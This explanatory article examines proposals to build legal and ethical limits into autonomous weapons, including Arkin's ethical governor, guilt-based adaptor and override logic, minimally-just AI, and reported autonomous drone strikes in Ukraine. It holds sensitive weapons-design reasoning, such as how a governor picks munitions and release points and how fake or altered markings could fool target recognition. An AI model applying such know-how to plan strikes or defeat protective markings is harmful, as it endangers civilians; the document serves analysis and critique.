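# Building ethics into autonomous weapons: value sensitive design, moral agency and accountability

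## What does it mean to build ethics into a weapon?

An autonomous weapon identifies, selects and engages targets without intervention by a human operator once someone activates it. Some engineers and philosophers propose building legal and ethical limits into the weapon's hardware and software, so that it holds fire where a conscientious soldier would. They expect this to reduce civilian deaths. Critics reply that a machine cannot be held accountable for a killing, however good its limits are.

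Suppose an armed drone finds several dozen enemy soldiers standing close together in a cemetery, burying a comrade. One missile would kill most of them. A commander may already have banned strikes on cemeteries. If not, an operator watching the video may notice families among the mourners and call off the attack. Or the drone's software may hold a map of the cemetery and a rule that blocks weapon release inside it. The mourners survive in each case, but a different person makes the judgement that saves them. The commander makes it days before the funeral, the operator while watching it, and the programmer perhaps years earlier. Ronald Arkin, an American roboticist, has simulated a similar case. People who talk of building ethics into a weapon mean putting such rules in its software, and much of the argument is about how far software can do the work of the commander and the operator.

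### What counts as an autonomous weapon

Governments discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade before they agreed on a description of them. The Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, who chairs a group of government experts on the subject, told delegates preparing the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* that the group had adopted one by consensus on 4 September 2026. The group works under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty on arms such as mines and blinding lasers. Its draft of 3 September described a combination of weapons and technical components that together can identify, select and engage a target with force without intervention by a human operator. The version shown on screen the next day used the words "is capable of", and in den Bosch recorded that they apply to the whole description, according to the United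 Nations machine transcript of that session. A system therefore falls under the description if it can do these things, whatever its designers intended.

A weapon can still count as autonomous when humans are involved before the launch. The group had already provisionally agreed on this in an earlier draft, the CCW GGE on LAWS's *Rolling Text* (2025), which includes systems whose target parameters are set by a human operator. On the last day, In den Bosch made the distinction more precise. If the people planning an attack have themselves picked out a particular enemy formation, that is a specific group of targets. If they have only named a class of objects, and the system selects which members of the class to attack, the weapon is autonomous. In the cemetery case, a drone that officers send against that gathering would have a specific group of targets, while a drone they send to look for armed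 men anywhere in the district would be autonomous, even if both are the same model with the same missile.

United States military policy uses a similar definition. It covers any weapon that, once activated, can choose and attack targets without further input from an operator, and it expressly includes weapons that an operator supervises and can override. Sari (2026), a legal scholar, adds that the American directive defines an operator as a person, which suggests that a program supervising the weapon would not count as one.

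None of these definitions mentions artificial intelligence, and they include weapons that don't use it. Radar-guided guns such as the American Phalanx have defended ships for decades by firing at incoming missiles that match preset criteria, without modern machine learning. Some broader definitions include land mines. Many military drones, however, are not autonomous weapons, because a remote pilot makes every decision about force. With all autonomous weapons, according to an explainer by the Turkish outlet Anews, the person who activates the weapon may not know exactly which target it will hit, or when and where. This uncertainty is the practical reason for wanting limits built into the weapon.

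### Reports from Ukraine

It is harder to establish whether any army has used such a weapon to kill people. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, concluded that full autonomy did not exist on the Ukrainian battlefield, according to The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots*. Its researchers found software doing parts of the job, such as reconnaissance, target recognition and navigation. The most valuable part was steering on the final approach, which raised the hit rate of small piloted attack drones from 10–20% to 70–80%, largely because the drone no longer needed a steady radio link or a very skilled pilot. But some of the think tank's evidence dates from 2024, and drones have changed quickly since.

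In May 2026, Teslova (2026), in *Ukraine using AI-powered drones to strike Russian targets deep behind front lines*, relayed a weapons analyst's statement that crews can launch hundreds of Ukraine's Hornet drones towards a rough area more than 100 miles away, and that AI then directs the drones onto Russian military targets as they find them. If nobody approves the strikes, the Hornet is an autonomous weapon by any of the definitions above, but the analyst does not make clear whether anyone does. A month later, a senior figure in Ukraine's defence industry made the unproven claim to New Scientist that ten drones with no human oversight had killed a couple of Russian soldiers two years earlier.

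The most detailed case is a Russian attack of 6 July 2026 in the city of Zaporizhzhia. A small winged drone was heading for a petrol station when it crashed into a wall, and the debris killed three civilians, according to Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026), a Norwegian report that draws on The New York Times. Ruberry's (2026) headline, *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*, presents the drone's autonomy as fact. According to IBTimes Australia's *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians*, Ukrainian investigators believe that Russian operators sent the drone to the general area and that it then picked its own target, most likely the propane tanks, because its developers had trained it to recognise such objects. The investigators cite Nvidia minicomputers in the wreckage of this and other drones, and the absence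 of communication antennas.

A missing antenna is good evidence that nobody was steering the drone at the end, but weaker evidence that software chose the target. A drone loaded before take-off with a picture or the coordinates of one particular petrol station would not need an antenna either, and on in den Bosch's reading, people would have chosen that target. The investigators also belong to one side of the war. The reports therefore make it plausible, perhaps likely, that software has chosen human or civilian targets in Ukraine, but they do not prove it. Anews notes that public information often does not establish how far humans took part in a given attack. The incentive to remove them is clearer, because jamming cuts the link to the pilot and a drone that needs no link flies on. McAuliffe (2026), in *Russia‑Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully autonomous drones*,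 worries that such incentives will remove people from targeting completely.

### The rules that a weapon would have to follow

International humanitarian law (IHL), also called the law of war, applies to autonomous weapons as it does to rifles. Its first rule for an attacker is distinction, which allows attacks on combatants and military objectives but not on civilians or civilian objects. The soldiers grieving in the cemetery are still combatants, while their relatives are civilians. A military chaplain at the graveside is protected despite wearing a uniform, a distinction that is hard to make from camera images.

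Proportionality applies once there is a lawful target. It bans an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive relative to the expected military advantage. The law doesn't specify how much civilian harm a given advantage can justify. Killing forty soldiers on the eve of an offensive may bring a greater military advantage than killing the same forty a week after a ceasefire has become likely, and a drone's video feed doesn't show which situation applies.

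Attackers must also take precautions. They must do what is feasible to verify the target, choose means and timing that spare civilians where they can, and cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the civilian harm would be excessive. The duty to cancel matters most here, because an autonomous weapon with no radio link cannot receive an order to stop, so any ability to call off the attack after launch must be built into the weapon.

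The law also protects people who are out of the fight. A soldier who is unconscious or too badly wounded to defend himself, or who clearly shows that he wants to surrender, is no longer a lawful target, so long as he commits no hostile act and does not try to escape. His uniform and face have not changed, so software that correctly recognises him as a soldier will get this case wrong unless it can also recognise a change in what he is doing.

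Rules of engagement are a force's own orders on when and how its members may use force in a given mission, and they are often stricter than the law. For example, IHL does not put every soldier in a cemetery off limits, but a commander may still forbid the strike out of decency, or because pictures of a bombed funeral would turn the province against him. An engineer can implement this order easily because a boundary on a map is simple to store and check. The legal standard of "excessive" harm is harder to encode. Legal duties also differ between countries. Turkey's delegate reminded the expert group that her country has not joined Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, the 1977 treaty that sets out many of the rules described above. Anyone who wants to write "the law" into a weapon therefore has to decide which country's obligations to include.

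### Design, checks and training

The phrase "building ethics in" covers at least three activities, and people on both sides of the debate switch between them without saying so. One is a way of running a design project. In value sensitive design (VSD), designers identify early on the values at stake and the people who could be affected, then turn those values into technical requirements. A team that cares about civilians' lives and about a commander's ability to change his mind might require that an abort command work until a few seconds before impact. The result can be an ordinary radio and a button, and the finished weapon need not contain anything that represents a value.

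Arkin's ethical governor sits between the part of the system that proposes an attack and the part that carries it out. It checks each proposed lethal action against coded rules and blocks any that breaks them. Jason Scholz and Jai Galliott propose a similar but narrower idea, minimally-just AI, in which a weapon recognises protected people and objects, such as those under a red cross, and does not attack them. Both are built-in constraints, meaning limits that the weapon's hardware or software enforces, so they do not depend only on users following orders.

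A system can also learn its behaviour from examples. Engineers could show a network many situations in which an attack would be permissible and many in which it would not, and let it find the pattern. Nobody writes the rule down or can read it off afterwards. The systems reported from Ukraine learn in roughly this way, but they learn to find things. The Hornet's developers, for example, trained it on thousands of hours of footage of Russian military equipment. A network can be excellent at recognising a propane tank and still be unable to recognise that people are queuing beside it.

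The three approaches leave investigators with different evidence after a bad strike. If the designers used VSD, investigators can ask for the list of requirements and check whether it left anyone out. If the weapon has a governor, they can look up which rules fired or failed to fire. If its behaviour was learned, they have only the training examples and a large set of numerical parameters, which makes the fault harder to trace.

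### Moor's ethical agents

In a 2006 paper, the philosopher James Moor classified machines by how ethics enters into them, and writers on autonomous weapons still use his terms. An implicit ethical agent is a machine designed to avoid certain bad outcomes without using any ethical concepts itself. Moor's examples include the cash machine and the autopilot. A military example predates computers. The Hague Convention of 1907 on submarine mines forbade states to lay anchored contact mines unless they became harmless as soon as they broke loose from their moorings. A mine that complies does not explode if it later drifts into a fishing boat, because a switch has disarmed it.

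An explicit ethical agent represents ethical categories or rules and uses them to decide what to do. A drone with an ethical governor is the obvious candidate, since it stores an entry for "protected site" and has a procedure that uses it. A network that has only learned to stay away from ambulances probably belongs in the same category as the mine, even though it is much more sophisticated.

A full ethical agent can make ethical judgements and give reasonable justifications for them, and Moor's example is an ordinary adult human, to whom we usually attribute consciousness, intentions and free will. The soldier who will not fire on the funeral is one. She can say why she refused, she can change her mind when someone shows her that the mourners are carrying mortar shells, and her superiors can court-martial her if she was wrong. (Moor had a fourth and lowest category, for machines whose use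 merely has ethical consequences. Every weapon ever made qualifies.)

Hardly anyone claims that present designs are full ethical agents. The proposals aim at implicit or explicit ethical agency, and "ethical" in "ethical governor" means no more than that. Readers who think it means a machine with a conscience will find the project absurd or alarming for the wrong reason.

### Four senses of "responsible"

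Suppose the software fails, the drone fires into the cemetery, and eleven relatives die. Saying that the drone was responsible may mean only that it caused the deaths, as a landslide can. The crew who launched the drone and the programmer who drew the map wrongly are also among the causes.

Moral responsibility means deserving blame or praise for an act. It normally requires a moral agent, someone who could understand the reasons against the act and could have acted on them. Legal liability depends on the consequences that a court or treaty attaches to the act. Convicting a person of a war crime generally requires proof of a guilty state of mind, whereas a state may owe reparation for an unlawful strike even if no individual committed a crime. Accountability is the duty of an identifiable person or body to explain what happened and bear the social or legal consequences. A commander may have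 to explain a strike even if it turns out to have been lawful.

One kind of responsibility often exists without another. A government can compensate the families of the dead while insisting that no one was at fault, and a programmer can feel guilty about a mistake that no court would try him for. Critics of autonomous weapons worry about cases in which everyone involved can fairly point to someone else. The commander relied on a tested system, the programmer could not have foreseen these deaths, and a drone is not something that can deserve blame. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap, meaning that a machine has caused harm for which no one can fairly be held responsible.

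Supporters of built-in constraints answer that the eleven relatives matter more than the theory, and that a weapon that blocks some unlawful attacks is better than one that blocks none. Many would add that the people who build and launch it remain as answerable as before. Opponents can accept that the constraints save lives and still object that someone must be able to answer to the families of those the weapon does kill, and that the weapon cannot be that someone, however well it behaves. The constraints may well make a weapon behave better, but that would not settle whether anyone answers for what it does.

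## How would a weapon check its own attacks against the rules?

Ronald Arkin and his colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology had a working prototype of the ethical governor by 2009, and later designers still borrow from it or disagree with its approach. In *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning*, Dennis and Fisher (2018) survey programs that reason about ethics with explicit rules and report that the governor is generally considered the first. It is named after the device that James Watt fitted to steam engines to keep them within safe limits. In a drone, the governor limits the control software, which finds targets and proposes attacks.

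Arkin, Ulam and Wagner (2016), in *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems*, describe the governor as a component that an engineer could add largely without redesigning the rest of the system. In the prototype, the control software proposes an attack on every enemy it identifies, so any restraint the simulated drone shows comes from the governor.

### From a proposed attack to a verdict

Say the control software proposes firing a missile at a group of soldiers. Before the drone fires, one part of the governor collects evidence. It turns the proposed action, the sensor data, the boundaries of the mission and any outside intelligence into short true-or-false statements, such as "the target is inside the kill zone" (the area where the mission allows attacks) or "the target is near a medical facility". The governor recalculates these statements for every proposal, so its evidence changes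 if a truck has driven up to a clinic since the last one.

The program stores each rule in memory as a small record, which Arkin's group calls a constraint. The record contains the rule's type (prohibition or obligation), its origin in the law of war or the rules of engagement, a description in plain English, a switch that turns it on or off, and a logical form. The record that protects cultural property describes a ban on attacking buildings dedicated to religion, art and science, among others. Its logical form applies the ban if just two conditions are true: the drone has identified the target, and the target is near a cultural landmark. The description is for human readers. The program uses only the logical form to reach its verdict, so any nuance that an engineer leaves out of it has no effect on the weapon.

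A small logic program then goes through the rules. One prohibition that applies is enough to stop the attack. If none applies, the program looks for an obligation to fire, such as "Enemy convoys must be engaged", and it needs at least one. Write λ for the system's certainty about what the target is, τ for the minimum certainty that the mission demands, F₁ to Fₘ for the prohibitions and O₁ to Oₙ for the obligations. An attack can go forward only if

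λ ≥ τ, and none of F₁ … Fₘ is true, and at least one of O₁ … Oₙ is true.

The demand for an obligation is unusual, because IHL prohibits certain acts and mostly leaves soldiers free to hold fire. Arkin, Wagner and Duncan (2009), in *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems*, argue that mere permission is too weak a basis for a machine's use of lethal force. They want someone to have stated beforehand which targets the weapon must attack, partly so that this person accepts responsibility for the order. If whoever writes the rules forgets an obligation, the weapon holds fire, but if they forget a prohibition, it may fire at something they would have wanted to spare. A soldier who may lawfully shoot can still decide not to, out of pity or unease. The governor has no equivalent step, so the weapon fires once the conditions hold and the expected civilian harm is tolerable.

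The certainty threshold works separately from the rules. For each object the drone notices, its perception software is supposed to supply a class, such as combatant or noncombatant, and a certainty. Commanders set the threshold for each class before the mission. *Governing Lethal Behavior* (Arkin and Briggs, 2010), a set of lecture slides on Arkin's book of the same name, states that the response is null if the certainty is below the threshold. The drone could then try to improve its certainty, perhaps by circling for a better view. How much safety the threshold provides depends on whether the certainty figures are accurate. Even if they are, a threshold of 95% would let through up to one wrong identification in twenty among targets that only just reach it.

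Arkin's group stores the two sets of rules separately. The coded law of war goes into long-term memory and applies to every mission, while the rules of engagement for a particular mission go into short-term memory and change with the orders. Changing the coded law takes "two-key" permission, meaning that two authorised people must each consent. This prevents a lone officer from deleting the protection of hospitals, for example, but it doesn't guard against mistakes the original programmers made when they turned the law into code.

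If the logic program rejects an attack, it signals a gate in front of the weapons to suppress it. The drone continues its mission, and the governor reports which rule blocked the attack so that the planning software or a commander can find an alternative. The program treats an enemy who has surrendered or been wounded as a noncombatant and notifies friendly forces to take him prisoner.

### The funeral

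Arkin's group tested the governor on a simulated drone that flies a fixed route and is allowed to attack groups of soldiers, small convoys and tanks inside two kill zones. The drone carries four Hellfire missiles and two 500-pound GBU-12 guided bombs. In the first kill zone it finds enemy soldiers at a funeral, a case similar to the cemetery example in the previous section.

The control software identifies the soldiers and proposes an attack. The evidence includes four true statements: the target is in the kill zone, the drone has identified it, it is a gathering of troops, and it is near a cultural landmark. The programmers classed the cemetery as a landmark, so both conditions of the cultural property rule hold. The governor blocks the attack and reports the reason, without reaching the step where it would count possible casualties.

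The scenario follows a decision that people made without software. The Associated Press reported in September 2006 that the US military had declined to bomb a group of Taliban at a funeral. In the simulation, a simple rule can reproduce that outcome, but it is based on much less than a person might consider, and the funeral itself is not a factor. The cultural property rule would not protect the same mourners in an unmarked field half a mile down the road. If enemy soldiers set up mortars among the graves and started firing, the rule as coded would still block the attack, although a site can lose its legal protection when an enemy uses it for military purposes.

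### The convoy

The second kill zone is harder. The drone identifies an enemy convoy with a hospital a short distance to the west, a heavily populated apartment building to the north and a stationary taxi to the south. According to the published account, no prohibition applies at this stage, and the order to attack enemy convoys creates an obligation to attack. The governor must then find a way to attack that keeps civilian harm within permitted limits.

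It does so by trying out weapons and release positions, using invented figures for what each weapon does to a convoy of two to four vehicles:

| Weapon | Chance of neutralising the convoy | Radius of harm to combatants | Radius of harm to noncombatants | Radius of structural damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain gun | 2% | 0.5 ft | 1 ft | 0.5 ft |
| Hellfire missile | 20% | 10 ft | 20 ft | 10 ft |
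| GBU-12 bomb | 90% | 1,000 ft | 2,000 ft | 500 ft |

The radius for noncombatants is twice the radius for combatants, which builds in some caution about civilians. How much harm the governor accepts depends on a military necessity score from 1 to 5 that reflects the target's priority:

| Military necessity | Most civilian harm allowed |
|---|---|
| 1 | None |
| 2 | Low |
| 3 | Medium |
| 4 | Medium |
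| 5 | High |

These values are also hypothetical, and the table gives no casualty figures for "low", "medium" or "high". At level 5 it allows every category of harm, so only a prohibition could then stop the attack. The governor needs the score because, as discussed in the previous section, a drone's camera cannot show how much a target matters to the wider war. A person has to put that judgement into the system beforehand.

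The governor selects the GBU-12 and searches for a position from which to release it. Some positions would put the hospital inside the circle of structural damage, and the rule protecting hospitals forbids these regardless of the convoy's military value. Others would damage the apartment building, which no specific rule protects, but the governor rejects them because they would cause more deaths than the necessity score allows. Eventually it finds a position that damages neither building but may kill the people in the taxi.

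The governor allows that attack because no prohibition covers taxis, no release position reduces the expected civilian deaths to zero, and the target's score allows some harm. The mission description sets the score at 2, which permits low harm. A later passage calls the necessity "moderate", which might mean 3, but the taxi's occupants are at risk either way. A score of 1 would have forbidden the same attack, since that row allows no civilian harm. The occupants' survival therefore depends on a score that someone entered before anyone knew the taxi would be there.

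It seems odd that the rules, as the scenarios apply them, protect a cemetery more strictly than a hospital. They forbid an attack on the soldiers simply because they are near the cemetery, but allow one on a convoy near the hospital as long as the blast does not reach the building. The low civilian casualties reported are also hard to reconcile with the bomb's radii. A building 600 feet from the impact would escape structural damage but still be well inside the 2,000-foot circle in which civilians may be hurt, and the account does not explain how the program counts people who are indoors.

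### Which weapon does the search choose?

Arkin and colleagues say that the governor follows a principle of "double intention", which they take from the political philosopher Michael Walzer. An older doctrine excuses civilian deaths that an attacker foresees but does not intend, if they are proportionate. Walzer adds that the attacker must actively try to reduce those deaths as far as possible. The published pseudocode, an outline of the program in near-English, appears to do less than Walzer requires.

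The search begins with the most effective weapon. Among the release positions from which that weapon would neutralise the target, the program rejects any that break a prohibition and selects the one with the least "carnage", a combined estimate of casualties and structural damage. If that carnage is acceptable given the target's military necessity, the program returns the weapon and position. It tries a less effective weapon only if the more effective one has no acceptable release position. The search therefore minimises harm across one weapon's release positions, without checking whether another weapon would do less.

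In the convoy case, the GBU-12 passes, so the program never evaluates the Hellfire. By the table's figures, a Hellfire would spare the people in a taxi parked 30 feet from the impact. One missile has only a 20% chance of neutralising the convoy, but the drone carries four, and if their chances were independent, four missiles would succeed about 59% of the time (1 − 0.8⁴). A commander might reasonably prefer the GBU-12's 90% chance and accept the danger to the taxi, or might think 59% is good enough against a low-priority convoy if it spares the passengers, but the program doesn't offer anyone that choice.

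The ordering can be defended. Attackers have to take feasible precautions, and nobody expects them to use a weapon that will probably fail. A drone that fires four missiles and misses has also warned the convoy, which may scatter towards the hospital. But the code could address those concerns and still compare weapons. It could set a minimum effectiveness, test every option that meets it and choose the one with the lowest expected harm to civilians. Someone would then have to decide how much effectiveness to give up to save a life, a decision that is already implicit in the present ordering.

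The outline also has a smaller flaw. After examining all the positions, it tests the variable "Carnage", which holds the figure for the last permissible position examined, when it should presumably test the lowest figure found. This error may be only in the write-up and not in the actual program. In a weapon, such an error could cause it to reject an acceptable attack or approve one based on the wrong number.

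### What the simulations tested

Both scenarios ran in MissionLab, a simulator in which Arkin's laboratory designs and tests robot missions. They showed that the governor's logic can block an attack for a stated reason and can shift a bomb's release point away from protected buildings. No real drone flew, and no soldiers faced the same cases for comparison, so the simulations did not test Arkin's hypothesis that such systems could eventually behave more humanely than human fighters.

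The simulations also assumed correct target recognition. Dennis and Fisher point out that the case studies give the program the relevant information as part of the scenario. The drone starts with the information that the convoy is an enemy convoy and that the building to the west is a hospital. Arkin and colleagues acknowledge that identifying targets this accurately was beyond the state of the art in most situations, though they believe machines will eventually do it better than people. If perception software mistook the mourners for a convoy on an ordinary road, the governor would correctly apply its rules to that mistaken identification.

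Musandu (2014), an independent researcher in Nairobi, objects to the design itself. He thinks a fast-moving weapon should not have a checkpoint, and that a fixed list of constraints cannot cover the variety of real combat and may block many lawful attacks. He also finds it strange to build a weapon that generates indiscriminate attacks and then add a component to catch them. He would instead build the legal checks into the switch that activates the weapon and let the system learn from earlier engagements.

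Musandu's last complaint is partly fair, but Arkin never meant the governor to work alone. His full architecture also includes "ethical behavioural control", which would shape the control software so that it proposes fewer unlawful attacks to begin with. The lecture slides quote his admission that these were initial thoughts in need of more research. Arkin's group deliberately kept the governor from learning during missions, because an operator cannot take responsibility for rules that may change after launch. Musandu is right that this leaves every correction to people on the ground, but it also means they can know which rules the weapon took off with.

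### The guilt variable

The governor acts before the weapon fires. Arkin's group designed a companion program, the ethical adaptor, to act afterwards. *An ethical adaptor*, a conference paper of December 2009, introduced it, and the group's later overview describes it at length. The adaptor keeps a running number called guilt. Arkin and colleagues stress that the robot feels nothing and that the number only changes how it behaves.

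After each attack, the drone estimates the damage from its own sensors and from reports by people on the ground, then compares the estimate with the governor's prediction. If the estimate exceeds the prediction by more than a set margin, the drone's guilt value rises. Criticism from operators or other friendly personnel can also raise it. The value never falls during a mission unless an operator overrides the adaptor. As it rises, the drone loses its weapons one class at a time, starting with the most destructive. When the value reaches its maximum, the drone loses all its weapons until a review has taken place, though it can still fly reconnaissance.

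The size of each increase comes from a formula adapted from a psychological model of human guilt:

guilt added = a × (weighted harm + operator input − the robot's guilt threshold)

The weighted harm combines friendly casualties, civilian casualties, and any civilian casualties or structural damage beyond what the target's importance allowed. The factor a is between 0 and 1 and shrinks as the mission becomes more important.

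In the worked example, an unmanned helicopter drops a GBU bomb on an enemy unit, having predicted no civilian casualties and no serious damage to buildings. Ground forces then find two dead civilians, and the drone detects a badly damaged building nearby. The two deaths add 1 point each, underestimating the civilian casualties adds 50, and underestimating the damage to buildings adds 25. The total is 77, which the mission's factor of 0.75 reduces to 57.75 before any operator input or threshold is included. If both of those are zero, a second mistake of the same size would take the score past the maximum of 100 and disarm the drone.

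The weights are arbitrary placeholders, as Arkin and colleagues say, but they still show what the adaptor treats as a fault. Two civilian deaths count for 2 points, while the failure to foresee them counts for 50. If the drone had predicted both deaths and gone ahead because the target justified them, its self-assessment would have added no guilt. The people in the taxi fall into this category. A drone could kill a few civilians in each of a dozen attacks, all predicted and within the allowed limit, and still have every weapon available for the next attack unless somebody criticised it.

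This makes the adaptor useful mainly as a guard against faulty predictions. If a drone keeps underestimating damage, something is wrong with it, and taking away its largest bombs is a sensible response even before anyone finds the fault. The scaling factor weakens this guard in important missions, where the same error adds less guilt. The adaptor also depends on the drone registering the harm. If the victims lie under rubble and no friendly soldier comes to look, the guilt level doesn't rise.

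### Accepting the mission

Another companion program, the responsibility advisor, is for the people who send the weapon out. Before a mission, the operator enters a name, a military identification number and the date of their latest training, which the system checks against a central record. The operator selects a mission that a commander has already approved, reads each obligation to fire in plain text and ticks a box to accept it. The screen then shows related cases from the news, with a summary of the laws that applied, followed by any prohibitions that have changed since the operator's training. The operator types their name to accept responsibility for the mission, and the advisor passes the rules to the governor. The procedure leaves a record of who authorised what, which may matter in a later inquiry.

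The advisor also handles overrides during the mission. Speaking to Communications of the ACM, Arkin described the override that stops an attack as a big red button that says "don't shoot". One operator can press it at once without explanation. To make the weapon fire after the governor has blocked an attack, the operator must read and acknowledge each rule the attack would break, and a second authorised person, ideally the operator's immediate superior, must agree. The system then sends a report to military lawyers and international authorities. Arkin, Wagner and Duncan do not generally recommend allowing operators to override a block, and suggest that it might be wiser to leave the option out so that the system can only err by holding fire.

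Their logic combines the two verdicts with an "exclusive or", so an override reverses the governor's verdict. If the governor permits an attack and the operator overrides it, the weapon cannot fire. But the governor recalculates its verdict with every new proposal. If an ambulance drives up and the governor's verdict changes to "do not fire" while the operator's override is still in force, the formula permits the attack even though both verdicts are now against it. The two-person check ought to catch this, provided that the programmers apply it to every change of state and not only when someone presses a button. A separate stop signal that always takes priority would remove the danger.

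The group tested the advisor by having an experimenter play an inexperienced user. One mission recreated the Taliban funeral. The advisor displayed a message that the mission obliged the drone to fire on enemy targets but prohibited it from firing on those near cultural property. The other mission drew on video of an Apache helicopter whose crew shot three insurgents planting a bomb, after which the pilot received an order to kill the one who was only wounded. Here the advisor displayed the rules on prisoners and the wounded. The test showed that the advisor could display the right rules. Later experiments would have to test whether reading them improves operators' decisions, and some operators may click past them without reading, as people do with software licences. Arkin told the magazine that he did not know whether the US Department of Defense would ever use the system. The Army had funded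 the project with a three-year grant of $300,000, less than he had received for any earlier defence work.

### Minimally-just AI

Jai Galliott and Jason Scholz (2018) think the governor is meant to do too much. In *Artificial Intelligence in Weapons*, they call it the most advanced prototype of "maximally-just" AI, which is designed to work out everything a weapon may and may not do. They argue that reasoning about proportionality and rules of engagement requires complicated logic, which can itself introduce fatal errors. Their alternative, minimally-just AI, leaves the choice of target to the normal military process and gives the weapon a short, hard-coded list of things not to hit.

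After a human orders a strike, the weapon approaches the target and looks for protected symbols such as the red cross, signs of surrender, and people no longer taking part in the fighting. Engineers could also load the locations of hospitals, schools and religious sites. If the weapon finds something protected in the target area that the planners did not expect, it abandons the order and follows a failsafe procedure. Galliott and Scholz want to prevent cases such as a missile hitting a Red Cross facility, or a guided bomb striking a railway bridge just as a passenger train arrives.

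This narrow design has the advantage that it can only prevent attacks. If the recognition software misses a red cross, the weapon hits what it would have hit anyway. A false alarm means a missed target, which can be serious for troops relying on the strike, but it does not direct force at anyone new. The governor also only blocks or adjusts attacks, but while a human orders every minimally-just strike, the governor's weapon generates its own attacks, and commanders may release it because they trust the governor.

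However, this approach does not resolve most of the difficult cases. In the convoy case, the weapon might recognise the hospital, but a taxi carries no protected symbol, and the weapon would not assess proportionality or look for a better release position. In the cemetery case, the outcome depends on what the planners knew. If they had overlooked the cemetery and it was on the weapon's list, the weapon would stop the strike. If they had seen it and ordered the attack anyway, the site would no longer be unexpected, and the weapon would carry on.

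Galliott and Scholz consider the objection that combatants will paint red crosses on their ammunition stores. They reply that this would be perfidy, a form of treachery forbidden by Additional Protocol I. They concede that many fighters ignore the law, so they add practical answers. A red cross is conspicuous, and armies can check suspicious ones against the Red Cross's information about its sites. A false symbol may even help armies tell fighters from civilians, because it shows where someone is cheating. Once planners have established that a symbol is false, it is no longer unexpected, so it will not stop the weapon. The system would log the event for later review.

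This works well against a trick that people have time to investigate, but less well when someone pulls a flag over a truck while the missile is in the air. In that case the trick succeeds, and the army has to find the truck again. Galliott and Scholz would presumably accept such losses in order to spare real ambulances. But the mechanism that lets planners dismiss a fake red cross would also let them dismiss a genuine one. The weapon can catch an honest mistake about a hospital, but it can't stop planners who are certain and wrong, or who don't care.

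A cleverer enemy might alter a symbol so that software misidentifies it but people still recognise it. Galliott and Scholz discuss an experiment in which markings that resembled wear and tear made a neural network classify every stop sign as a speed limit sign. A second team found that detectors, which first locate an object in a scene, still recognised the same signs every time. Galliott and Scholz side with the second team but say more research is needed. They propose sharing code and training images worldwide so that everyone can find and repair weaknesses. An enemy could also use this material to practise attacks.

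### Governors since 2025

Much of the recent work on governors concerns civilian robots. Arkin's laboratory made this shift early by adapting the governor for healthcare. Parkinson's disease can stiffen a patient's face, so a caregiver can easily misread the patient's feelings. Dennis and Fisher describe the adapted program, which detects cues such as raised voices and has the robot step in with a remark or a gesture. This governor starts actions itself, whereas the weapon version can only block or modify what the control software proposes.

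A design from March 2026 replaces much of the rule-writing with a language model. Aueawatthanaphisut and Aueawatthanaphisut (2026), in *A Real-Time Neuro-Symbolic Ethical Governor for Safe Decision Control*, built it for a simulated robot arm that works near people. The model reads a written description of a task and estimates the probability that the task is unacceptable. The governor combines this probability with two measures of the model's uncertainty into a risk score:

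risk = 0.6 × probability of an unsafe action + 0.2 × (1 − highest class probability) + 0.2 × variance of the probabilities

The arm does the task below a fixed threshold and otherwise moves to a safe position. The model learned from a public collection of everyday moral judgements, so engineers did not have to write a rule for each case.

In testing, the language model classified about 73% of the descriptions correctly. It missed 419 of the 1,285 unacceptable ones, nearly a third, and wrongly flagged 324 acceptable ones. Its error on new examples grew as training went on, a sign that it was memorising the training set. The uncertainty terms help little when the model confidently classifies a dangerous task as safe, because the task then gets a score close to the minimum. Some of these errors are tolerable in a robot arm that also has ordinary collision sensors. For a weapon, Arkin's older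 method has the advantage that an engineer can read the cemetery rule and see what is missing from it. But unlike a fixed list of rules, the language model can respond to situations for which nobody wrote a rule.

*Mechanical Conscience* (Batzorig, Ganbold and colleagues, 2026) addresses a different weakness. Earlier governors mostly judge one action or a short plan at a time, but a long series of individually acceptable actions can add up to something unacceptable. The paper presents a mathematical framework for networks of intelligent machines, not a weapon design. The framework tracks "mechanical guilt" over the whole course of behaviour. It could detect the dozen strikes that each kill a few civilians within the limit, which Arkin's adaptor would miss, but only if the designers wrote a norm that those strikes breach together, because it counts departures from norms rather than harm itself.

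The framework also treats violations differently. Arkin's prohibitions are absolute, so violating even one blocks the attack, whereas Batzorig and colleagues assign each violation a penalty. The supervisor then picks the action with the lowest total penalty, counting both violations and any departure from what the machine originally proposed. If the penalty for a violation is high enough, the norm works much like a strict rule, but if it is lower, the supervisor may accept a small violation to stay close to the original plan. This suits norms such as privacy or fairness, where some compromise is normal. A designer who used it in weapons would have to decide whether damaging a hospital could ever count as a small violation.

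Arkin has returned to weapons, now focusing on testing. *Towards Reliably Ethical Autonomous Weapon Systems*, an undated paper by Arkin, Wagner and colleagues that cites work from 2024, describes a project funded by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, that includes engineers from Lockheed Martin. The project aims to give a weapon a readiness score for a particular kind of mission. A score of 0 means the proposed use is illegal, 1 means a military lawyer judges that it just meets the law, and higher numbers mean it does better. Letters record abilities beyond the legal minimum, such as an A for deliberately reducing civilian harm. The score depends on the mission's ethical difficulty, the weapon's stated capabilities and its behavior in simulation.

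The paper describes the method but reports no results for any weapon. Its worked example is again the convoy between the hospital, the apartment building and the taxi. This time the testers intend to generate many versions of the scene, which could expose weaknesses that would not appear in a single staged run. A version with the taxi 30 feet from the convoy would show whether the system being tested ever evaluates the missile as an option before dropping the bomb.

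## How does value sensitive design turn values into requirements for a weapon?

In Arkin's simulation, the people in the taxi were in danger partly because of choices his group had made, and nobody who might ride in such a taxi had a say. Value sensitive design (VSD) is meant to bring other people into such choices. Batya Friedman, an American information scientist, and the psychologist Peter Kahn developed it in the 1990s for ordinary computer systems. Using VSD in a weapons project might lead to an ethical governor, but it might equally lead to a smaller warhead or a limit on the hours of use.

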